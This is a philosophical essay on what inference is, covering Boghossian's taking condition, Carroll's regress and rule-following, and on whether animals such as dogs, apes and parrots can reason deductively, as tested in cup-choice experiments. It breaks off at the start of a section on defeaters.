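When Glock asked in what sense animals might be rational, he set inference aside because it seemed to him to presuppose language. Whether it does depends on what an inference is. Suppose Anna wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, and concludes that the streets are wet. Her brother Tom hasn't thought about the weather, but he has taken a pill that makes people believe the streets are wet. Both beliefs have causes, but only Anna has a reason for hers. If it turns out that she only dreamt the rain, she will have to reconsider whether the streets are wet, but Tom won't, because he didn't base his belief on the rain.

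Philosophers say that Anna *bases* her belief about the streets on her belief about the rain. Inferring is a way of basing one belief on another, but it is hard to say what inferring involves.

### When one belief causes another

Another belief caused Anna's belief, whereas a chemical caused Tom's. That difference isn't enough to make Anna's step an inference, because a belief can cause another belief without being a reason for it. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) uses an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer the second from the first. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, because the first belief leads to the second in the wrong sort of way.

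A more direct causal connection, without the detour through the coffee, would still not be enough for an inference, as Boghossian's example of the habitual depressive shows. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately thinks "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Tom could be in a similar position if he took a pill that did nothing until he thought of rain and then made him believe that the streets are wet.

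According to Boghossian's *taking condition*, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He adapts the condition from a remark of Gottlob Frege's to allow for false premises and bad reasoning. The depressive doesn't meet it, because he doesn't take his own enjoyment to show anything about suffering. The idea behind the condition is that reasoning is something a person does, with the aim of working out what her other beliefs support.

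Boghossian thinks the condition explains two more things. The first is that a mathematician ought to be upset to hear that her premises make her conclusion likely but don't guarantee it, whereas a scientist may not mind. The difference seems to lie in how each took the premises to bear on the conclusion. The second is that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though, as Boghossian assumes, it follows from them. An ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the long proof in between. This second point is less persuasive, because even if inference doesn't require taking, nothing in an ordinary person's mind leads from those axioms to that theorem.

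A related argument starts from G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". It is similarly absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, argues that explaining this absurdity is a better requirement on a theory of inference than the taking condition. The absurdity shows at most that Anna can't infer something while *denying* that her premises support it, so it doesn't rule out inference by a creature with no opinion about what supports what.

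The taking condition doesn't solve the problem of deviant chains either, as Boghossian admits in a footnote. Suppose a detective takes the evidence to show that the butler did it, and is so excited that he falls downstairs. The bump on his head leaves him convinced of it. Taking the evidence to support this conclusion caused him to believe it, but he didn't infer it. The taking must also produce the conclusion "in the right way", so everyone in this dispute still needs an account of what the right way is.

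### Carroll's regress

It is natural to suppose that taking the rain to support a conclusion means believing that it does. But adding another belief can lead to trouble, as Lewis Carroll showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In his dialogue, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
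- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further claim, C, which says that if A and B are true, so is Z. The Tortoise grants C, but then asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles now needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, so is Z, and after that he needs E. Some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps written down and says that several million are still to come.

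Every claim that Achilles adds is true, but adding them doesn't help, because the Tortoise treats whatever is supposed to get it from premises to conclusion as another premise, and accepting premises isn't enough to draw a conclusion. The same thing would happen to Anna if her taking the rain to support her conclusion were one more belief from which she had to reason. She would then need to take *that* belief, together with the rain, to support the conclusion, and so on, so she would never reach a view about the streets.

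Boghossian objects to treating Anna's belief about support as a background belief, one that affects her reasoning without being a premise. He argues that a premise differs from a background belief only in that the thinker bases her conclusion on the premise, and basing is what the theory was supposed to explain. He also asks what would entitle Anna to the belief. Presumably it would have to be more than a lucky guess, and it is hard to see how she could justify it without already drawing some logical conclusions.

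The belief may also be too sophisticated for many people who reason. Boghossian describes a boy, Luke, who sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree during a game of hide-and-seek. Luke thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may not have the idea of one belief justifying another. The philosopher Philip Pettit requires only thoughts about how propositions are related, not thoughts about anyone's beliefs. Luke would still need the idea of one proposition following from another.

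### Rules and dispositions

One way to stop the regress is to say that taking consists in following a rule. Suppose someone's policy is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. When an email arrives and she answers it, she treats its arrival as a reason for answering, and we needn't assume she also believes that it is one. Similarly, Anna might follow *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*".

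This would explain why people who can draw one conclusion of this form can draw others on subjects they hardly understand. Boghossian can tell that if every Malament-Hogarth space-time lacks a Cauchy surface, and *x* is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then *x* lacks a Cauchy surface. Readers can agree with him without knowing what these terms mean.

A person can do what a rule prescribes without following it. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* describes a natural way to explain the difference, which it calls the intentional account: a person who follows a rule intends to conform to it and acts on that intention. For example, a woman whose rule is to answer every email that needs a reply intends to do so, notices that a particular email needs one, and infers that she should answer it now. But if every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, then each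 inference requires another, and nobody could ever make one.

We could avoid this by dropping the intention. On a dispositional view, following modus ponens is just being disposed to believe *q* when one believes *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Boghossian objects that our dispositions are finite, whereas a rule covers infinitely many cases. He also thinks that a person's following the rule explains why she has the disposition, which it couldn't do if following the rule were just having the disposition. Above all, the depressive has a disposition too. John Broome tries to repair the view in *Rationality Through Reasoning*. He thinks that reasoning is operating on the contents of one's attitudes by following a rule, and that a person who follows a rule is disposed both to take the step and to have it seem right to her, in a way that leaves her open to correcting it if she checks. This improves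 on the simple dispositional view, since there is nothing in the depressive's leap from fun to suffering for him to check. But requiring the step to seem right to the person is very like requiring taking.

Another suggestion is that the rule operates below the level of the person. Some mechanism in Anna's brain registers the form of her premises and produces the conclusion, and she need not know that it exists. Boghossian allows that this may be how quick, automatic thinking works, but denies that it could account for reasoning as something a person does, where she is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from one belief to another. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian's paper, agrees that sub-personal mechanisms couldn't satisfy the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a modest version of the condition.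 They hold that when rules built into the architecture of a mind guide a step between thoughts, the thinker already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, though explicit taking requires more.

Boghossian concluded in 2012 that rule-following can't be analysed in other terms and that we have to accept it as a basic fact about thinkers. If he is right, there is no analysis of rule-following from which a regress could start. But this leaves us with little idea of how to find out whether a given creature follows a rule. It is also not obvious that someone who favours the taking condition should appeal to rules. Valaris argues in *What Reasoning Might Be* that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own take on her evidence, and that the rule-following model fits this badly.

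### Seeing that it follows

Or it may simply *strike* Anna that the streets must be wet if it rained. Philosophers call such an impression an intuition, and someone can have it without believing it. For example, it may still seem to you that there are more whole numbers than even numbers after a mathematician has convinced you otherwise. Since an intuition isn't a belief, it is less tempting to count it as a further premise.

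In 2012 Boghossian rejected this idea because he couldn't see how an intuition would entitle Anna to her conclusion unless she could already reason from it. He has since changed his mind. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) distinguishes two regresses. One concerns how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she had to infer that they do, she would already need to have taken something else to support that, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases she has a vivid impression, not inferred from anything, that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

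The other regress concerns how the taking leads to the conclusion. Here Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, her general intention controls her stroke, and she doesn't have to deduce anything.

The comparison also helps Boghossian's opponents. If an intention can rationally guide a stroke with no inference in between, then a person can move sensibly from a mental state to an action without first taking one to support the other. His opponents can then ask why Anna couldn't move from her belief about the rain to her belief about the streets in a similar way. Boghossian would answer that the player has an aim and a view about how to achieve it. But many everyday inferences don't seem to involve either. Anna, for example, remembers the rain, thinks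 of wet streets and reaches for her boots.

Boghossian says that in such cases the aim and the taking are tacit. Someone with a new phone follows the instructions for unlocking it one by one. Later she unlocks it while thinking about other things, though she can recall the instructions if something goes wrong. This shows that tacit guidance is possible. But the phone's owner once followed the instructions explicitly, and hardly anyone learns to draw simple conclusions by first rehearsing the rules of logic.

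In discussing how thinkers monitor their own inferences, Shea notes that something seems to be missing when a conclusion merely pops into the mind. The thinker has no sense that the conclusion follows, and this sense seems to affect whether she is entitled to believe it. But it is hard to say what the sense is without turning it into a belief about her own reasoning.

### Inference without taking

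Sometimes a thinker can't say what led her to a conclusion even when she stops to consider it. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, imagines a post office customer who watches the clerk serve the person ahead of her and is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and handling of the packages, but she couldn't name any of these cues or say how they relate to kindness. Siegel thinks the customer has inferred that the clerk is kind. Her conclusion is better or worse depending on the information that led to it. If the clerk handles packages gently only out of habit, this is a poor basis for thinking her kind, and the belief is worse for relying on it.

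A defender of the taking condition could say that the customer at least takes *some features or other* to show that the clerk is kind. Siegel replies that the clerk's manner leads the customer to her conclusion, not this vague thought. If she has a vague sense of having good grounds, that is because she was already responding to those grounds. The defender could instead say that the customer takes these particular features to show kindness without being able to know that she does. But then it is hard to see what the hidden taking adds to her response to the features.

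Siegel doesn't define the kind of response that makes a step an inference, but she contrasts it with others. Someone who thinks "Sixteen people fit in this room" might next think "Sixteen days till the next full moon" just because of the rhythm. Someone who associates salt with pepper may think of pepper whether she has just thought that the soup needs more salt or that salt keeps roads from icing over. In neither case does the second thought depend on the claim in the first. Siegel suggests that the depressive's case may be more complicated, because he may think that his having fun is an anomaly and infer from this that there is much suffering. If so, he is reasoning, but from a premise that Boghossian didn't mention.

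Siegel's post office case shows that a belief can rest on grounds, and be good or bad because of them, even when the believer can't identify them. This doesn't refute Boghossian if he is describing only the reasoning that people can become aware of. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think people gain by inference. He thinks it is enough for inference that one of the person's own representations depends causally on another in the right way. Both he and Boghossian still need to explain what the right way is.

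Hilary Kornblith goes further and applies a theory of this kind to animals. Glock's frog doesn't learn from its mistakes and will suck up one pellet of birdshot after another, but a piping plover does learn. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure possible predators away from its nest, and it stops doing this for a particular creature once it has learnt that the creature is harmless. Kornblith thinks we can explain this only if the plover combines what it perceives with stored information, and he calls the process reasoning because its steps depend on the content of the plover's representations.

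Boghossian replies that the depressive's steps depend on content too, which is a good objection to the claim that *any* dependence on content makes a step an inference. But the depressive has one fixed transition between two subjects, whereas the plover, on Kornblith's description, uses its information about an individual to decide what to do about that individual. A theory of inference should explain why this difference matters, even if simpler learning turns out to explain the plover's behaviour.

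### Buckner's lowest bounds

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, Cameron Buckner tries to say how little an inference could require. He wants to show how a creature without language could make a practical inference, which is one whose conclusion is about what to do. He takes from Davidson the idea that such inferences are fundamentally judgements about what *kind* of situation one is in. An animal could make these judgements by similarity. It would represent its situation as having certain features, match those features with what it has learnt about earlier situations, and treat the new situation accordingly.

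Buckner gives the example of lions hunting giraffes. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull. But lions in one African reserve have reportedly learnt that giraffes get stuck and trip in a sandy river bed, and they hunt them there. On Buckner's account, such a lion can see this giraffe, in this place, as the sort of animal it can catch, without having to formulate the premise that sand makes giraffes vulnerable.

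A reaction to a similarity would count as an inference only if the animal's judgement depends on how the animal itself represents the situation, so that the features it matches could be its own reasons for what it does. This makes the step rational from the animal's point of view. Whether the step is also a good one depends partly on whether those features fit the animal's environment. The animal can't inspect the process that compares situations, but it should have some control over the result. For instance, if it is sensitive to how good the match is, it might hold back when the match is poor.

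Buckner replaces the belief about support with a sense of similarity, which many animals might have. This also helps with Carroll's regress, since the lion doesn't have to add "this giraffe resembles the ones we caught" to its premises and then reason from the longer list. The account is less helpful with deduction. If a giraffe is either in the river bed or among the trees, and it isn't in the river bed, it must be among the trees. This follows even if the situation resembles nothing the lion has met before. Buckner's account sets a lower limit for one kind of inference, and deductive inference may have a different one.

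### Four tests for an inference

Siegel, Kornblith and Buckner disagree about a good deal, but their less demanding accounts suggest four tests that don't mention taking:

1. The states have content. They represent things as being a certain way, and things may not be that way.
2. The step depends on how those contents are related, and the thinker can make the same kind of step with new contents.
3. The thinker gives up the conclusion, or becomes less sure of it, when she loses a premise and has no other grounds.
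4. The step can be mistaken, so that there is a difference between inferring badly and not inferring at all.

The requirement that a step carry over to new contents is the hardest to apply to animals. In experiments on exclusion, for instance, an animal that finds one of two cups empty and picks the other may be making an inference, or it may merely have learnt to avoid empty cups. But the requirement can also demand too much. The reasoning of Hurley's monkey about rank carries over to new individuals but not to fruit, and it would be strange to conclude that the monkey never infers anything about rank.

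The depressive differs from Anna in how he responds to losing a premise. If he decides that he wasn't really enjoying himself, he won't conclude that there is less suffering in the world. Siegel gives another example of the connection between a conclusion and its grounds. A woman takes an unusual dislike to her pizza because the pepperoni is salty, looks greasy and reminds her of an enemy who loves it, though she doesn't know that this is why. If the next bite were less salty and the grease turned out to be glare from the lights, she would dislike the pizza less.

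People don't always pass this test. Siegel mentions someone who knows that a café is closed on Mondays but doesn't respond to that knowledge, and still plans to have lunch there on Monday. Forgetting is a different case. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a belief keeps its original basis even after the believer has forgotten what it was. So an animal that keeps a conclusion after losing track of its grounds may still have inferred it. But if the animal would keep the conclusion even when it registers that a premise is false, that counts against an inference.

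The possibility of mistakes matters because a theory that counted only good steps as inferences would rule out bad reasoning. Someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained, forgetting that the street cleaners come on Tuesdays, has made a poor inference. The woman with the café in mind has made no inference from its closing day, good or bad. But a frog also makes a mistake when its tongue misses a fly, so this test is of little use without the others.

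A defender of the taking condition would say that this still leaves out the reasoner. Boghossian asks us to imagine someone who thinks of a premise and then finds himself thinking the conclusion. For this to be an inference in the sense that interests Boghossian, the thinker must make the premise his basis for believing the conclusion, we must be able to assess the conclusion as resting on good or bad reasons, and he must be responsible for how well he reasons. A person's digestion can also work well or badly, but we don't blame him for it, because he doesn't control it. Boghossian thinks that only an agent who is trying to find out what he has reason to believe, and who takes his premises to support his conclusion, could meet these requirements. He doubts that plovers have the necessary control. But he includes children, since we tell them not to jump to conclusions, and we wouldn't say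 that to someone who couldn't help it.

Responsibility is a good reason to care about taking, but it seems to be something additional to the connection between premise and conclusion. The customer in the post office based her view of the clerk on something, whether or not anyone could fairly blame her for it. Suppose Tom takes another pill, which makes him believe *q* whenever he believes *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", on any subject, and makes him drop the conclusion when he loses either premise. He sometimes makes mistakes with long or confusing premises, and corrects them when he looks again. By the four tests, he now infers that the streets are wet, so the pill has taught him to reason. Boghossian's remaining question would be whether it ever seems to Tom that the rain *shows* anything about the streets.

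## Can animals reason deductively if they cannot explain their reasoning?

Deduction is probably the hardest kind of inference to attribute to an animal. If the premises of a deductive inference are all true, the conclusion must be true too. Buckner's lions can hunt giraffes without deduction, but philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about a dog that supposedly used it.

### Chrysippus' dog

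The story comes from Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC and developed much of its logic. His own account hasn't survived, but the sceptic Sextus Empiricus reported it some four centuries later. A hunting dog arrives at a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds that its quarry went down neither, and rushes off down the third without stopping to sniff. Aberdein, in *Logic for Dogs*, quotes a translation in which the dog "in effect reasons" as follows:

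1. The animal went this way, or that way, or the other way.
2. It did not go this way.
3. It did not go that way.
4. So it went the other way.

Logicians call this form of argument *disjunctive syllogism*: P or Q; not P; so Q. The dog uses it twice, once for each path it rules out. The form is valid whatever P and Q are about, so a creature that had mastered it could use it on causes or culprits as well as on paths.

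The story is interesting because the dog takes the third path without sniffing it. If it had sniffed, it could have followed the scent. In 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated in front of King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms, and one of them, Matthew Wren, argued that dogs excel at smelling and not at reasoning. Coleridge later suggested that the breeze had carried the scent from the last road to the dog's nose. Aberdein thinks this objection misses the point, since dogs might be able to reason in this way even if the dog in the story didn't. That's right, but the objection does show that an experiment would need to leave the animal no way to find the right option except by eliminating the others.

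Other critics accept that the dog didn't find the answer by smell, but deny that it reasoned. In the first century, Philo of Alexandria attributed its choice to natural instinct. We can describe the choice with a syllogism, but we could describe a person's search the same way, and people seldom think of syllogisms when they look for things. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the dog ran on "as if" it had used one, and Chrysippus may have meant no more than this. But saying that the dog acts *as if* it reasoned doesn't explain what it does instead.

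### Negation without "not"

José Luis Bermúdez has suggested that animals could use what he calls *proto-logic*. In ordinary logic, "not" can be attached to any complete thought, including a complicated one such as "the hare went left or right". Bermúdez thinks an animal could do without this kind of negation if it could represent *contraries*, which are pairs of states that exclude each other, such as present and absent or safe and dangerous. Chrysippus' dog would represent the quarry as absent from the first path and absent from the second, and would connect those absences with presence on the third, much as it might connect a growl with a bite. It could then expect the quarry on the third path without having a thought that contains "or" or "not".

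Michael Rescorla (2009) offers a different account in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*. Drawing on robotics, he suggests that the dog has a mental map of its surroundings and keeps track of how likely the quarry is to be in each place. Suppose the dog starts out treating the three paths as equally likely, and would miss the scent on the correct path one time in ten. When it smells nothing on the first path, the probability of that path should fall from a third to about 5%, and each of the other two should rise to about 48%. When it smells nothing on the second path either, the third path should rise to about 83% and the first two should be left with about 8% each, so it makes sense for the dog to run down the third path without sniffing again.

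Nothing in this process has the form "P or Q". *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* emphasises that such maps have a geometrical structure rather than a logical one, but a robot or an animal can still use them rationally. The calculation also explains why the dog's behaviour looks so much like deduction. If the dog never missed a scent, the probability of the third path would rise to 100%, and the dog would behave as it would if it were reasoning deductively.

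Either process might well pass the tests for an inference. The disagreement is about which kind of inference the dog makes. Melis and Monsó favour deduction, at least for some animals, relying on an argument from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Apes rule out options in tasks that involve locations, causes and objects that have gone out of sight. Disjunctive syllogism alone would explain all these cases, whereas Bermúdez has to find a new pair of contraries for each subject and Rescorla needs separate principles for maps of places and maps of causes.

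This is a good reason to look for a general ability, but the tasks may be less varied than they seem. In many of them, the ape is trying to find out where some food is, even if the clue is that a shaken cup makes no sound, so the single pair *present* and *absent* could cover many of these cases. Burge's argument would be stronger if the same ape could also rule out, say, one of two possible companions or one of two ways of opening a box.

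### Does logic require thinking about thoughts?

Bermúdez doesn't introduce proto-logic only because it is simpler. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he argues that creatures without language could not have the full version. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To reason with "or" and "not", a thinker must understand how the truth of a compound thought depends on the truth of its parts.
2. To understand this, she must be able to think about thoughts and about whether they are true.
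3. To think about a thought, she needs to hold it in mind in a form that shows its logical structure, and only sentences of a public language can do this.
4. So only a creature with language can reason with "or" and "not".

If this is right, an animal that deduces must be capable of meta-representation, and no animal without language can deduce. Philosophers who believe in a "language of thought", a code in which the brain computes, might object to premise 3. Bermúdez replies that such a code works below the level of the person, so a thinker can't use it to think about her own thoughts.

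The first premise seems weaker to me than the third — 

a thinker might use "or" correctly without ever considering what makes an "or" thought true. Suppose Anna knows that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and she finds that they aren't in the coat. According to premise 1, she needs to understand that if one part of a true "or" thought is false, the other part must be true. But to apply this to her keys, she would have to reason that one of two thoughts is true, that the first isn't, and that the second therefore is. That is itself a disjunctive syllogism. If she could reason with "or" only by thinking about truth in this way, she could never begin, for much the same reason that Achilles never got the Tortoise to its conclusion.

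Bermúdez could answer that the ability to reason with "or" and the ability to think about truth arise together, with neither coming first. But then thinking about truth would no longer explain how Anna reaches her conclusion, and it would be unclear why a creature without such thoughts couldn't reach it too. Whether any such creature does is a question for experiments.

### Two cups

The simplest experiment uses two cups. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* — 

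a later study that used hidden breadsticks — traces the design to Grether and Maslow, and the psychologist Josep Call later adapted it. In Call's 2004 version, an experimenter shows a great ape two empty cups, puts up a screen, and hides food in one of the cups behind it. The experimenter then removes the screen, reveals that one cup is empty, and lets the ape choose. An ape that guessed would be right half the time. Many apes immediately chose the other cup, and they also did so when the only clue was that a shaken cup made no noise. Researchers have since reported similar success in other primates, some birds, domestic dogs and children as young as 23 months.

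An ape could pass this test by only avoiding empty cups. In a 2022 study, Call tried to rule this out. He hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier while a third cup stood untouched. He then removed one cup of the pair and let the ape choose between the other cup of the pair and the third cup. Apes preferred the other cup of the pair when the removed cup was empty, but had no preference when it had contained the food. Apes that were only avoiding an empty cup would have had no preference in either case.

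Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have proposed another explanation, which they call a *minimal* model of possibility. On this view, an ape guesses that the food is in one cup and treats the guess as a fact, without considering that it might be in the other. If cup A turns out to be empty, an ape that guessed A switches to B and an ape that guessed B keeps its guess, so both pick B. Such an ape would also pass Call's 2022 test, since it would never have guessed that the food was in the untouched cup. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, points out that replacing one guess with another doesn't require the thought that the earlier guess was wrong, so the ape's thoughts could all be about cups and food.

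### Four cups

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a harder test for children, published in 2016. The experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D, then reveals that A is empty. There must now be a sticker in B, while C and D each have a one-half chance of containing one. Different ways of choosing lead to different results:

- A child who works out that B is certain, and wants a sticker, should always choose B.
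- A child who merely avoids A has three cups left and will choose B a third of the time.
- A child who makes one guess for each pair will end up believing that there is a sticker in B and another in, say, C. Since both seem equally good to her, she will choose B half the time.

A child would also choose B half the time if she chose each cup in proportion to its probability, because B would count for twice as much as C or D. So a score of 50% shows that a subject is doing more than avoiding the empty cup, but not whether she is guessing or weighing probabilities.

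Three-year-olds chose B more often than chance, whereas younger children and chimpanzees have tended to choose the cup certain to hold a reward only about half the time. Melis and Monsó suggest that the younger children have trouble with "or" rather than "not". A child who thinks that the sticker is in A or B must keep two incompatible possibilities open at once, but she can think that it isn't in A by considering the possibilities one after the other. Children can deny false statements at about age two, well before they master disjunctive syllogism.

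In 2019, Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported that a grey parrot called Griffin had passed the four-cup test. The result is striking, but it comes from a single bird. Griffin also had years of training in using English words, so he isn't an ideal example of a creature without language.

Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues adapted the test for olive baboons in 2021. The baboons chose a cup and then chose again from the remaining three. Only four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. When their first cup was empty, these four chose its partner more often than the one-third chance rate, and two of them did so more often than the one-half rate that Leahy and Carey's model predicts. If the first cup contains food, its partner must be empty, so the baboon should choose from the other pair. But the three baboons that had individually done well after an empty cup did this two thirds of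 the time, which is exactly the chance rate.

Chimpanzees tested by Jan Engelmann and colleagues in 2023 showed nearly the opposite pattern. When the experimenter revealed an empty cup, they chose the other cup in that pair on only 48% of trials, but when the experimenter removed a cup with food in it, they chose from the other pair on 85%. Both results were about equally far above chance, which was 33% in the first case and 67% in the second. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees reason with probabilities and have no special notion of certainty.

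### One orangutan and nine chimpanzees

In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) tested 19 great apes with both procedures: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. When the experimenter removed an empty cup, the apes chose the certain cup on about 40% of trials, only slightly more than the 33% expected by chance. When the removed cup contained food, they moved to the other pair on 69% of trials, close to chance.

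A five-year-old orangutan did far better when she could make both choices herself. After finding an empty cup, she chose the other cup in that pair on 12 of 13 trials, and after finding food, she moved to the other pair on 17 of 19. She did well from the first session, so she is less likely to have gradually learnt a trick. When the experimenter removed the first cup instead, she chose the cup certain to contain food only half the time.

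She might have been following a simple rule of staying with the pair after losing and leaving it after winning. To check, Jones and Call ran a further experiment in which they sometimes hid both pieces of food in the same pair, so that an ape that found food should stay with that pair. They tested the nine apes that had shown some success, along with six other chimpanzees. The apes did take some account of where the food had gone. But when the two kinds of trial were mixed, they no longer distinguished properly between an empty and a full cup in the original trials, and the orangutan made some of the errors the rule would produce. Jones and Call concluded that the four-cup problem is beyond great apes, at least in this form, though they allowed that the varied procedure may have overloaded the apes.

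An earlier experiment relied much less on the animals' memory. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which held a whole grape, and then offered them half a grape in exchange for their choice. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen where the whole grape went, and on about 53% when a screen had blocked their view. If they had treated their guesses as facts, as in Leahy and Carey's model, they should have been equally unwilling to trade in both cases.

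In the most relevant version, nine chimpanzees chose a cup and then learnt what was in the other one. They accepted the smaller piece only about 13% of the time when the other cup was empty, so that their own had to contain the whole treat, but about 71% of the time when the other cup was full and their own had to be empty. Six of the nine made this adjustment reliably. Avoiding an empty cup can't explain their choices, because they never saw into the cup they had chosen.

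The test also avoids a problem with other evidence that chimpanzees consider alternatives. Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees act to save two pieces of food when a falling stone might knock away either one. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, a comment on that study, objects that the chimpanzees may just have wanted the left piece *and* the right piece, without thinking that the stone would hit one *or* the other. The half-grape test had only one hidden treat, so an animal that wanted both wouldn't know when to trade.

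Even so, Jones and Call acknowledge that the four-cup test also can't rule out that the chimpanzees were adjusting probabilities rather than deducing. The two are hard to separate because, as Rescorla's calculation shows, ruling out a cup and reducing its probability to zero lead to the same choice when an animal sees clearly that the cup is empty.

### Deducing without explaining

Suppose, though, that some of these animals do deduce. One might then argue as follows:

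1. Some animals reason deductively.
2. Those animals cannot explain their reasoning.
3. So reasoning deductively doesn't require the ability to explain one's reasoning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it would be a problem for Brandom, who ties having reasons to the practice of giving them. One animal that deduces reliably would be enough to support the first premise, which isn't about apes in general. Candidates include the orangutan and a chimpanzee called Velu, who made the right decision on all 24 trials of an early version of the half-grape test. But each may have used a method other than deduction, and the experiments don't settle which method it used.

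The likelihood of the first premise also depends on what deduction involves. Melis describes a demanding view on which a thinker deduces only if she is guided by the logical form of her premises and understands that any argument of that form is valid. No experiment with cups comes close to showing that an animal meets these conditions. But the view may also exclude much human reasoning, since people's performance on logical puzzles often varies with the subject matter. It would be odd to deny that Anna has deduced where her keys are just because she has never considered what her argument has in common with arguments about hares.

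Boghossian's taking condition requires less than this, and Melis thinks an animal could meet it through a feeling. People solving problems often sense that a step is right or that something is off, and this affects whether they go ahead. An ape might feel sure about the second cup without having any thought about evidence or validity. Melis argues that because the feeling doesn't represent a claim such as "this follows from that", it adds nothing that would need further justification, so it doesn't start Carroll's regress.

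A feeling like this might distinguish inferring from merely being caused to believe something, but it wouldn't distinguish deducing from other kinds of inference. Melis says the feeling is the same for a deduction as for a generalisation from experience, except perhaps in strength. In experiments with people, Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that such feelings tracked a conclusion's plausibility more closely than its validity. So if apes do deduce, the feeling isn't what makes their reasoning deductive.

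A defender of the argument could replace the first premise with a weaker one, that some animals rule out options and settle on what remains. The evidence for this is much better, and Bermúdez and Rescorla can both accept it. The conclusion is then only that a creature can make inferences that closely match deductions without being able to explain them. This is still a problem for anyone who thinks a creature must be able to give reasons to have them, because the chimpanzee's choice depends on what it saw in the other cup, and what it saw favours that choice.

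"Explaining" can mean several things, so the second premise is less obvious than it looks, even though no ape in these experiments said anything about its reasoning. A child asked why she chose cup B might say "because it's not in that one", which gives a premise but not the rule that connects it with her choice. Most adults could explain a little more but could not name the rule, and hardly anyone could prove that the rule is a good one without relying on it. If deduction required that much explanation, almost nobody would deduce. The interesting claim is that a creature can deduce without being able to give even its premises, and the animals seem to be good examples of this.

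But the argument doesn't show that these animals deduce without *evaluating* their reasoning. Suppose Anna has a stroke and loses the ability to speak, write or understand language. She can no longer explain why she looks for her keys in the bag, but she might still hesitate because the light was poor when she checked her coat. Explaining one's reasoning requires a thought about it and a means of expressing that thought. An ape clearly lacks the means, but that doesn't prove that it lacks the thought or the capacity for meta-representation. To draw that conclusion, we would need something like Bermúdez's claim that thoughts about thoughts require language. And anyone who accepts his whole argument must reject the first premise, since he denies that creatures without language can reason with "or" and "not".

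The experiments don't settle the matter in the animals' favour either. A chimpanzee might take the half grape because it thinks the whole one may not be under the cup. It could think that without thinking about its own guess, although Jones and Call's title says that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong. To test whether a chimpanzee can also assess its grounds, an experimenter would have to give it reason to distrust what it had seen, such as a cup that looks empty when it isn't.

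## Do any animals weigh evidence as evidence?

A reason to distrust what one has seen is a *defeater*, epistemologists' term for new information that removes some or all of the support for a belief.

Suppose Amy tells Tom that it is raining. If Tom then looks out and sees a dry street under a blue sky, he has an *overriding defeater*, which is evidence that the belief is false, and he should believe that it isn't raining. Suppose instead that he can't see out but learns that Amy's weather reports are wrong as often as they are right. This is an *undermining defeater*. It shows that Amy's word is a poor reason to believe it is raining, but it isn't evidence that the weather is dry, so Tom should go back to having no opinion. Niederl and Virányi, who use Amy as their example, say that undermining defeaters change the status of other evidence.

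Melis and Monsó think that a creature must evaluate evidence to respond to a defeater like this one. The rustle gave their gazelle an overriding defeater, and the gazelle needed only to wonder whether a predator was near and take in the answer. Amy's record, by contrast, doesn't bear directly on the weather. Tom has to pick out her report as his evidence for rain and judge that it is likely to mislead him before her record can affect what he believes. He can do this without thinking about his own beliefs or putting anything into words, so Melis and Monsó see no reason in principle why an animal couldn't do it too.

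Weighing evidence as evidence is hard to recognise in behaviour. An animal might stop following a source simply because each time it finds nothing, it thinks "no food here" and becomes a little more frustrated, until it gives up. Melis and Monsó therefore look for an animal that distrusts a source that has misled it before, even on their *first* encounter in new circumstances, but still readily follows another source that has never misled it.

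### Monkeys, dogs and grapes

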